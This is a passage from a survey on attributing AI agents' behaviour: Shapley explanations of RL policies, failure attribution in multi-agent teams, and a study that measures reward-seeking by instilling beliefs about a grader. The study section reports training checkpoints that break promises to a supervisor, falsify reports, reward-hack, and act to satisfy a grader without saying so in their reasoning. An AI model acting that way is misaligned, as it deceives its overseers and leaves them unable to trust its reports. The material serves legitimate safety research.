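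The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and no model could repair five of the runs. Canale and Soulis cite evidence that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on earlier tests, which compare a diagnosis with a human or model label. Here, however, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

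A successful repair shows that the run could still be saved at that step, though the first mistake may lie earlier. The repair does not show that the same model would have prevented the failure. In a second test, five models monitored runs in progress, with no information about how they would end, and could replace one action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst at intervening in live ones, perhaps because the runs in the first test were already known to have gone wrong.

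## Explaining behaviour learned by reinforcement

Replaying a run can show which step led an agent to refuse a refund, but not why the agent tends to refuse doubtful cases, because that tendency comes from training. Researchers have used Shapley values to explain trained policies that plan a drone's route, dock a vessel or time traffic lights. But a Shapley value divides up a payoff, and a trained policy has several possible payoffs that are easy to confuse.

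### The action, the return and the estimate

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things one might explain: the action the agent chooses, the return (the sum of rewards that follows), and an estimate of that return made by the agent or an observer. They extend their earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and argue that other applications often left it unclear which of the three was being explained.

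One example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each giving the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the car turns right because the sign points that way, but the route to the left is equally long, so the direction on the sign doesn't affect the length of the trip. The car ignores the distance on the sign, but an observer could use it to predict how long the trip will be.

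The players are the features of the state $s$, and the Shapley formula is the usual one. Only the payoff changes. For the action, the payoff of a set $C$ of known features is

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

This is the average probability of action $a$ over all states that share the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only those features, this one has the smallest mean squared error relative to the original policy.

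Hiding a feature can change the return only by changing what the agent does. An estimate is different, because the feature feeds into the forecast directly and the agent's behaviour stays as it was. If the features are hidden only while the agent is in state $s$, the two payoffs are

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \tilde\pi_s(C) \text{ in } s \text{ and } \pi \text{ elsewhere}\big]$$

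$$\hat v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

where $G$ is the return and $\hat V$ is the estimate.

### A baggage cart on four squares

Suppose an airport trains a baggage cart to reach a gate on a grid of four squares. Each move costs 1, and driving into a wall costs a move and leaves the cart where it was. The cart has learned these moves:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
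| Row 2 | Right | Gate |
| Row 1 | Right | Up |

Each run starts on one of the three squares outside the gate, with equal probability. The cart also passes through the bottom-right square whenever it starts at the bottom left, so the bottom-right square gets half of all visits and the other two get a quarter each.

Take the cart's move to the right from the bottom-left square. With neither feature known, the chance of moving right is 1/2. If only the column is known, it is 1, because the cart moves right from both squares in column 1. If only the row is known, it is 1/3, because most visits to row 1 are to the square where the cart goes up. The Shapley values are

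$$\phi_{\text{column}} = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac13)\big] = 0.58, \qquad \phi_{\text{row}} = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac13-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\big] = -0.08$$

The return from this square is −2 whether the cart goes right or up first, so both features score zero for the return.

Knowing the features matters more at the bottom right. With neither feature known, the cart drives into the wall half the time and needs two moves on average to reach the gate. With only the row known, it needs 1.5 moves, and with the column known, it needs one. The table gives the scores for both squares, assuming that the cart's estimates of its return are accurate.

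| Square and feature | Action taken | Return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, column | +0.58 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Bottom left, row | −0.08 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Bottom right, column | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.29 |
| Bottom right, row | +0.08 | +0.25 | −0.04 |

An engineer who mistook the table's last column for the one before it would conclude that knowing the cart's column adds almost half a move to its route at the bottom left, when it adds nothing. At the bottom right, the row's values in those two table columns have opposite signs. Knowing the row shortens the cart's route by a quarter of a move, but it lowers the estimate slightly because row 1 also contains the square farthest from the gate.

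This sort of mistake is easy to make because many trained agents contain a network that estimates the return, and running SHAP on that network is simple. The scores then explain the network's estimate rather than the return itself. To measure a feature's effect on the actual return, the engineer has to hide the feature from the agent, let it act, and add up the rewards. Chaduvula and colleagues cite recent evaluations of SHAP in reinforcement learning that also show its limitations for causal interpretation.

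### States the agent could never meet

The payoffs for the cart average only over squares it visits. Suppose the engineer instead treats the column and row as independent and scores the move up from the bottom right square. With the row hidden, the software draws row 2 a quarter of the time. Column 2, row 2 is the gate, where the run ends, so the cart never chooses a move there. A neural network would still return some probability $x$ of going up from the gate, and the row's score would be $0.125(1-x)$. That score could be anything from 0 to 0.125, depending on an output that never affects a real cart.

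Averaging over visited states avoids this, but it makes the scores depend on where the agent usually goes. If every run started at the bottom left, the row's score for the move right from that square would change from −0.08 to 0 and the column's from 0.58 to 0.50, even though the policy would be the same. Scores from two airports may therefore differ only because their traffic differs.

Beechey and colleagues considered two other ways to remove a feature. One is to train a new agent that never sees it, but the new agent solves a different problem and its training may not converge to a policy. The other is to replace the feature with a special value, but the original agent never learned that the value means "unknown".

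The choice matters even when nobody disputes what the agent did. Beechey and colleagues imagine two versions of the car at the junction. Both turn right when they can read the whole sign. If the direction is hidden, one turns at random, while the other still turns right because it recognises the distance. The direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first version, while each scores 0.25 for the second.

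The problem is worse for an agent whose state is a long text. If an engineer deletes the tool result that gave the customer's fare class but leaves a later message that quotes it, the resulting history is one that no real run would produce. Averaging over real histories that share the remaining text is hardly possible, because long histories almost never repeat. The practical solution is to resample the run from the tool result onwards.

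### Two rewards, one policy

Even with a perfect removal rule, scores for an agent's actions cannot reveal what its training rewarded. LIME and SHAP query a system on a list of inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and calculate the scores from the outputs:

$$\phi = \Phi\big(f(z_1), \dots, f(z_n)\big)$$

If two policies trained on different rewards give the same output on every queried input, they get the same scores when the queries, weights and comparison data are also the same. Any method that infers the reward from the scores will then give the same answer for both policies, so it will be wrong about at least one. If the policies choose their actions at random, their estimated scores may differ by chance, but those differences contain no information about the reward.

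Suppose that, of the two airlines whose training differed only in a bonus for not paying, the first team learned to apply the refund rules and the second learned to refuse everyone. An uninsured economy passenger asks to cancel a week-old booking because of a change of plans. Both teams refuse the request and every copy of it with some words deleted, because deleting words does not make the passenger eligible, so every word scores zero for both teams.

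The engineer could tell the teams apart by testing one eligible request, and should try this. But the engineer would first have to think of both possible rewards and then find a case where they favour different actions. The scores for the original request don't show which case to try. If two policies agreed on every possible input, the difference in their training would not matter to customers, though it could still matter if the developers trained them further.

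Scores for the other two targets, the estimate and the return, don't solve the problem. Suppose a second baggage cart earned 1 for reaching the gate, with later rewards discounted by 10% per move, and learned the same moves as the first. Its estimate at the bottom left would be 0.9 instead of −2, so anyone who could query the estimates would see a difference. However, the method Zhao and colleagues used for their customer-service agents compares each run with others in its group and needs no such estimate. To score the return, the engineer has to supply a reward to count, which assumes the answer.

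### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Ordinary test cases make it hard to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever it believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and the two models act alike whenever it rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker and separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

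They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed an AI model following either preference, because a model could then simply have imitated it. The researchers gave both copies the same tasks and measured

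$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often style $f$ appears when the grader $G$ wants it and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The second is how often it appears when their preferences are swapped. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

Earlier experiments, which changed models' beliefs about only one party, had failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a style might reasonably infer that users liked it too. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve, and adopted it. Teaching the model that two parties have conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have taken less effort, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned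 that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, although that version's gaps had shifted towards users compared with the original model's. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes another check with two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, which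 Redwood thought had learned the hacking less strongly.

The main experiment used four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies to cover every pair of parties and three coding styles. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have merely become more responsive to any stated preference.

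Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
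|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, had similar results.

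This is much better evidence about a learned tendency than any score for the words in a prompt, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the behaviour change. However, the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The models also did not always recall what they had read. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so some cases where a model appeared to favour the grader may reflect a failure to recall what the leadership preferred. The results come from unfinished checkpoints on a narrow range of tasks, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves.

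They may not apply to other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project done during a training course, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will make a model noticeably more reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

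### Which habits training spreads

Comparing checkpoints shows that a habit has spread. To explain why, researchers have borrowed from population genetics, where a gene's future depends on how common it already is and how much it helps its carriers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this to training that compares each run with its group. If a share $\pi$ of runs show a behaviour and their average advantage is $\bar A$, each batch adds

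$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A$$

to the behaviour's log-weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose the behaviour earns $g$ standard deviations more than the alternative. Its average advantage is then $(1-\pi)g$, and the average for runs without it is $-\pi g$. Applying the rule to both groups and subtracting gives the change in the behaviour's log-odds:

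$$\Delta L = 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

A behaviour in 1% of runs therefore gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one in half of them, even if the reward favours both equally. The starting share can matter more than the size of the advantage. A behaviour that starts in 10% of runs with $g = 0.2$ reaches 50% in about 60% of the time needed by one that starts in 1% with $g = 1$. In the airline's team, a tendency to refuse that raises the reward only slightly, but was already common before reinforcement learning, could spread sooner than a rare tendency that raises it much more.

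The model's developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, although it could change greatly during training. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. An engineer can estimate both quantities from the training runs, but an explanation of the finished policy cannot provide them.

But a habit can have a positive average advantage without contributing to a run's success. If verdicts that leave out doubts also tend to be short, and short runs succeed more often, leaving out doubts will get a positive average even if only the shortness helps. Training would still spread it, so the calculation can predict that a habit will spread without identifying which part of it earned the reward. Rewriting only the doubts and scoring the runs again would separate the effect of leaving them out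 from the effect of length.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training setups and models. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

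Training in more varied environments may favour reward-seeking reasoning over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 batches equally among 10 environments, each with its own useful trick. Each trick gets 100 batches of reinforcement. With 100 environments, each trick gets only 10. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, so all 1,000 batches can reinforce that habit in either case. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

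Someone has to define a trait and recognise it in a run before these models can predict how often it appears. The predictions are also averages, so if the share of refusals in doubtful cases rose from 20% to 70% during training, the airline could say that training made such refusals more likely. But it could not say that a particular customer was refused because of training.

### Asking a language model to describe the policy

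Tables of scores and growth rates are hard to read, so an engineer may prefer to give a language model a log of states and actions and ask it to describe the policy in plain words. A description such as "the cart goes right until it reaches the last column, then goes up" is more useful than twelve Shapley values, and anyone can check it against the grid.

A language model's description of behaviour is more likely to be wrong when it includes a purpose. If the language model sees only the cart's moves, it cannot tell whether training penalised each move or rewarded arrival, because both reward schemes led to the same moves. It may still confidently present one of them as the purpose. SHAP has the same limitation, because the two policies are identical.

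A language model that narrates a policy's behaviour from a log can also misread the log, as one of METR's AI analysts misread its data. Or it can misjudge which steps mattered, as the models that Du and colleagues tested often did. A fluent account of a policy could contain both kinds of error.

The narrator may also describe how agents usually behave in an environment from its training data instead of how this agent behaved. The airline's rules come from a public test, so a language model's training data may include the rule that customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking. An engineer can check for this by training an agent under a 48-hour rule and giving the narrator the agent's log without the rules. If the narrator still describes a 24-hour limit, it is relying on its training data. Changing the names of the actions and places is an easier version of the same check.

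A good description should also predict new behaviour. The engineer can give the description to a second model that has not seen the log and ask it what the agent will do in cases the narrator never saw. The predictions must be more accurate than a simple guess. If the agent refuses 90% of requests, guessing that it always refuses is right 90% of the time but explains very little. The most useful test cases are those where the description and the simple guess disagree.

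An agent that is itself a language model can describe its policy in its chain of thought, but the description can be incomplete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at satisfying it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model tried to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

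## Finding which agent or message caused an outcome

The airline's engineer can't tell what to repair just from knowing that training made refusals more common. The booking agent wrote the refusal based on the rule checker's verdict, which the planner had passed on without checking.

### Agents as players

The Shapley formula can score agents as well as words. The agents become the players, and a coalition's payoff is the team's result when only the agents in that coalition take part. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose dividing a successful team's score this way, with a negative share for any agent that makes the team worse.

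Agent ablation takes fewer runs, deleting one agent at a time and scoring each by the drop in payoff. The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose the airline adds two checkers to review refusals, and the payoff is 1 if the team corrects a wrong refusal.

| Checkers present | Either one can correct it | Both must object |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One of them | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

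Ablation gives each checker a score of 0 if an objection from either is enough, because deleting one changes nothing, and a score of 1 if both must object, because deleting one loses everything. The Shapley value is one half for each checker in both cases. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a similar case in which three agents write the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent scores 0 by ablation and 14/3 by Shapley.

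Deletion scores of zero could lead an engineer to remove both checkers, which would eliminate the protection. Shapley values alone don't show whether an agent is a backup or a partner that the team cannot do without. Reporting both numbers avoids these mistakes and requires no extra runs, because the Shapley calculation already runs every coalition.

### Why a set of agents does not define a run

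The table treats "only checker 2 is present" as a single situation. Jiang and colleagues object that the same agents can produce different results depending on the order they act in, how the system routes messages, and which agents rely on which others.

Suppose that checker 2 reads checker 1's note and skips any case that checker 1 has cleared. To remove checker 1, the engineer has to decide what checker 2 will find in place of the note. If it finds a blank, it examines the case and corrects the refusal. If it finds a standard message such as "no problem found", it skips the case. The Shapley values are then

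$$\text{blank:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12$$

$$\text{standard message:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 0$$

The removal rule matters more for messages than for words, because the other agents act on whatever replaces the missing message.

Some coalitions hardly make sense. Without the planner, for example, nobody assigns work, so every coalition that lacks it has a payoff of zero. A planner that only forwards messages therefore gets as much credit as an equally essential agent that contributes its judgement.

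Yang and colleagues suggest a way to run coalitions that keeps as much of the original run as possible. The software replays the trace up to the first turn of a removed agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, while each removed agent either does nothing or is replaced by a fixed reference model. The proposal is theoretical, with experiments left for future work. They also state that the agents' shares add up to the team's score. This holds only if the team would score zero with every agent removed, which is unlikely when competent reference models replace them.

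### Tracing contributions through one recorded run

Jiang and colleagues avoid running coalitions by working from a single trace. A grading list specifies which statements in the final output earn points. A language model then works backwards from each of those statements, marking which earlier statements supported it and which agent made each connection. This gives a logical formula for what the statement needed. In one of their medical examples, a diagnosis worth 10 points could come from agents A and B together or from agent C alone:

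$$f = x_A x_B + x_C - x_A x_B x_C$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the agent is present and 0 if not. The method shares each term equally among the agents in it, so A and B each get $10(\tfrac12 - \tfrac13) = 1.67$ and C gets $10(1 - \tfrac13) = 6.67$. These are the ordinary Shapley values of the formula. An agent that only rewrote evidence gets no credit if the final answer could be based on the original.

They tested the method on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked independently so that ordinary coalitions were well defined. Its rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact Shapley rankings, compared with 0.58 for deletion. It needed about 14 model calls per question, instead of the 96 needed to run all the coalitions.

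The graph comes from a language model's reading of the trace, so Jiang and colleagues also checked 160 of its connections by experiment. They took a statement an agent had made, removed its supposed support from the agent's prompt, and ran the agent again. The statement appeared in 96% of runs with the support and 2% without it. Different language models produced graphs that differed in detail. In the worst comparison, two models' graphs shared only about 6% of their connections, although their rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.83.

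Tracing a statement to its sources does not always identify what decided the outcome. In the refund case, the method would trace the refusal to the checker's verdict and give the planner some credit for passing it on. The planner would get the same credit for passing on a sound verdict. Its mistake was failing to ask a question, and a graph of what the agents wrote does not include what they failed to ask.

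### What deleting an agent measures

Finding out what a message changed requires running the team of agents with a different message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this: deleting the agent, or replacing what it wrote.

The rule checker reads "health" narrowly in 70% of runs and broadly in 30%. Suppose the team always refuses after a narrow verdict and always pays after a broad one, so it pays in 30% of runs. Suppose also that deleting the checker, which leaves the planner without a verdict, lowers this to 10%.

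| Verdict | Chance of a refund | Compared with the checker's usual verdicts | Compared with no checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Broad | 1 | +0.70 | +0.90 |

Deletion raises the apparent value of both verdicts by 0.20, which is the value of having a checker. More runs would make the −0.10 estimate more precise but would not change it to −0.30.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version. Let $P_{\text{pres}}$ be the distribution of what a later agent reads when the earlier agent is present, and $P_{\text{abl}}$ the distribution when an empty message stands in for it. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap in the probabilities that they give to any event. If the later agent reads the message word for word, then

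$$\text{TV}(P_{\text{pres}}, P_{\text{abl}}) \ge 1 - \pi(\varnothing), \qquad |\text{bias}| \le \text{osc}(V) \times \text{TV}$$

Here $\pi(\varnothing)$ is the chance that the earlier agent would have sent an empty message anyway. The oscillation, $\text{osc}(V)$, is the difference between the highest and lowest expected payoffs across everything the later agent might read. A checker that always writes a verdict has $\pi(\varnothing) = 0$, so the distance is 1, and deleting its message gives the planner a prompt it would never otherwise receive. Neither formula depends on the number of runs. The bias can still be zero if the payoff does not depend on what the planner reads.

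Deletion still ranks a single agent's possible messages correctly, because every verdict gets the same offset. But it can mislead an engineer who compares agents, since an average verdict from the checker would score +0.20, while an average message from an unnecessary agent would score 0.

The experiment is less decisive than the theorem. Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in a three-agent team on 150 mathematics questions. At the 52 points where the message strongly influenced the answer and the alternatives differed in value, the measured bias averaged 0.20 in absolute value. Sampling noise inflates that figure, because positive and negative errors don't cancel when signs are ignored. With signs kept, the average was +0.02. Replacing the empty message with a neutral placeholder made no detectable difference. So deletion measures something other than a message's value,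 but these data don't show how much the two usually differ.

Deletion is still the right test when the engineer is considering removing the checker for good.

### Replacing one message and continuing the run

The alternative is counterfactual continuation, which Chen and colleagues call C3. It extends the resampling used on chains of thought to a whole team:

1. Keep the trace up to the point just before the message.
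2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages from exactly that context.
3. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish the run, several times over.
4. Average the payoffs for each alternative and subtract the average for the others.

With $n$ alternatives that each get the same number of runs, the score of alternative $j$ is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j}\hat Q_k$$

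where $\hat Q_j$ is its average payoff. Suppose the engineer obtains three narrow verdicts and one broad one and continues each four times. If the team pays in 0, 0, 1 and 4 of the four runs, the averages are 0, 0, 0.25 and 1. The first narrow verdict then scores $0 - 1.25/3 = -0.42$, and the broad verdict scores $1 - 0.25/3 = +0.92$. Every agent still takes part, so the later agents only ever read messages that the checker might really have sent.

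Jiang and colleagues call their deletion tests "C3-style", which could confuse a reader who compares the two papers, because in *The Trace Is the State*, C3 replaces messages rather than deleting them.

The scores are correct on average only if restarting from the trace is as good as restarting the real system. Chen and colleagues write this condition as

$$\mathcal{L}\big(Y, R \mid \text{do}(a),\ \tau\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(Y, R \mid \text{do}(a),\ S\big)$$

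Here $\tau$ is the trace so far, $S$ is the complete state of the system, and $\text{do}(a)$ means inserting message $a$. $Y$ stands for the later messages, $R$ for the payoff, and $\mathcal{L}$ for their joint probability distribution. Once the trace is known, also knowing the full state must not improve predictions about the rest of the run.

Anything that affects the rest of the run is therefore recorded, resampled or hidden. The software restores recorded state, such as a saved tool result, on every restart. It resamples random events, such as a tool failure, which adds noise but no bias if it draws them again with the right probability. Anything else is hidden state, and the method guarantees nothing when hidden state is present. Chen and colleagues advise assuming that a system has hidden state unless someone can show otherwise.

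For the airline, this means logging the input, output, version and side effects of every tool call. The trace also has to include the shared memory and each decision about which agent acts next.

### How many continuations a message needs

If $B$ is the total number of continuations at one point in the run, the noise in a score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the payoff varies once the message is fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, when the outcome is a coin toss. With that value, four alternatives and 16 continuations, the standard deviation is 0.29, about the size of the effect of the narrow verdict. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 533 continuations.

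The formula does not include the number of agents. Chen and colleagues compared its predictions with the noise they observed in six arrangements of agents, and the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance.

However, the formula covers only the noise from the continuations and treats the alternatives as fixed. In the example where the team always follows the verdict, $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the formula predicts no noise. But if the engineer compares the recorded narrow verdict with three new ones, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three are narrow too. The recorded verdict then scores zero, although it decided the outcome. Over many attempts, the score averages −0.30, the correct value, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Only more alternatives can reduce this spread. The engineer would need about 84 new verdicts to bring it down to 0.05, but only one continuation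 of each.

Chen and colleagues always tested the opening message. To measure reliability, they split each alternative's four continuations into two halves, ranked the alternatives separately using each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Team | Variance among the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
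| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Chain of five agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the shortest team to the longest, while the differences worth detecting shrink by a factor of about 25, so the opening agent's messages in the ten-agent chain would need roughly 50 times as many continuations to reach the reliability of the two-agent team. That agent only restates the problem, and the nine others can make up for a clumsy restatement. A near-zero score for an early message in a long run may therefore be accurate, and spending the whole budget there would be a mistake.

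Chen and colleagues tested whether a trained network could predict the scores and so avoid all these runs. They trained a critic, a small network that predicts the payoff from the context and a message, on 400 decision points from the two-agent team. They then used it to rank the alternatives at new decision points and compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations of each alternative. The critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29. Counterfactual continuation reached 0.69 with four continuations per alternative, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two independent references.

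The critic took much less computation to run because it used no continuations at the new points. A larger network might do better, but training the critic on four times as much data did not close the gap. The comparison also leaves out 21 of the 100 test points, where at least one method gave all four alternatives the same value. At these points there was often nothing to rank, because the team always solved the problem or always failed.

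All of these teams used small language models, with four or eight billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with checkable answers. They had 2 to 10 decision points and no tools that could change anything outside the trace. An airline's team differs from them in model size, type of task, number of decision points and access to such tools.

### Restarting a system that uses real tools

Restored copies of a saved environment can agree with one another without reproducing the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and had a fixed script continue from each, with no language model involved. Some of the tools failed at random. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5%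 of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved copies lacked only the original run's position in its stream of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every difference disappeared. The final grade had been the same throughout because the script retried failed tools, so comparing outcomes would have missed the problem.

To find out what one message did in a particular run, an engineer needs the same tool failures to happen again in the rerun. They don't need to repeat when the engineer averages over many continuations, because new failures are part of what is being sampled. Each continuation then needs its own random numbers, since five continuations with the same failures give only one sample of the tools' behaviour.

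Editing an agent's message also doesn't undo changes its tools have already made. If the booking agent cancelled the wrong reservation and the engineer rewrites its report to say that it cancelled the right one, the later agents will read a report that contradicts the database, which no real run would produce. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to restart from before the cancellation, using a copy of the database. The model must also still be available, which it was not when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

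A message's apparent sender also affects how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and text attributed to a user, a tool or memory. Depending on the setting, changing the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the airline's team, the planner might accept a verdict from the rule checker that it would question if a customer had written it. An engineer can test this by changing only the name of the verdict's sender.

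### Benchmarks that ask who failed and when

Continuing runs takes time and a system that can restart, so many researchers ask a language model to read the trace and name the culprit. Benchmarks for this task, called failure attribution, usually look for the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

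$$i^* = \min\{\,i : \text{the run succeeds if step } i \text{ is corrected}\,\}$$

In the refund case, either a broader verdict from the checker or a question from the planner would have led to a refund. Under the definition, the checker is at fault because it acted earlier, but that is a convention, and the airline might find it easier to fix the planner. The definition also fails if a run contains two mistakes that are each enough to ruin it, because correcting only one would not prevent the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) makes this objection and looks for a set of steps instead.

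The best-known benchmark is Who&When, from 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from a hand-built one (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). Human experts discussed each run until they agreed on the responsible agent and step. The best original methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* reports that even reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate. The paper's own eight-billion-parameter model, trained on replayed runs and deliberately inserted faults, beat large commercial models of 2025 by up to 18.18%.

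The latest method, from Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information each step used. It then works forwards, noting where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches produce at most four candidate causes, and a language model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

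This raised the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on the hand-built team's runs and 4.40 points on the others. The hand-built team had only 58 runs, so 3.45 points is two more correct answers. The method also had the best accuracy for naming the agent on those 58 runs, but not on the other 126. Liao and colleagues call the last stage counterfactual verification, but they don't rerun the system. The scores measure how often a model's judgement matches the experts', and both could be wrong about what a correction would have done.

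*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low step scores more to the benchmarks than to the models, because a failure can have several reasonable explanations and the answer key allows only one. This is plausible for cases like the refund. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports strict scores alongside more lenient ones, which also count answers within a fixed number of steps of the key as correct. Lenient scoring helps when an error spreads over neighbouring messages, but not when two agents are at fault at distant points in the run.

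The *Who&When Pro* benchmark establishes the cause of each failure by experiment. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error, and lets the run continue. It keeps only the errors that turn success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The benchmark contains 12,326 of these failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

These labels are better grounded than expert opinion, but one failed continuation is weak evidence. If a team would fail in 20% of continuations even without an inserted error, the benchmark would label a harmless error decisive 20% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that the benchmark doesn't report how closely its replays match the original runs.

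Some tests give the model both the trace and the correct answer to the task, which makes it easier to see where a run went wrong. An airline handling a customer's request rarely has a correct answer to compare against, so *BLADE* (2026) withholds it, along with any data that would reveal where the benchmark's makers inserted an error.

### Counting kinds of failure

Identifying the agent or message at fault in each run does not show what usually goes wrong. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied 150 traces from teams of language models and sorted the failures into 14 types, which fall under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports more than 1,600 traces in the wider collection and concludes from this work that poor coordination and poor design do as much harm as the mistakes of individual models.

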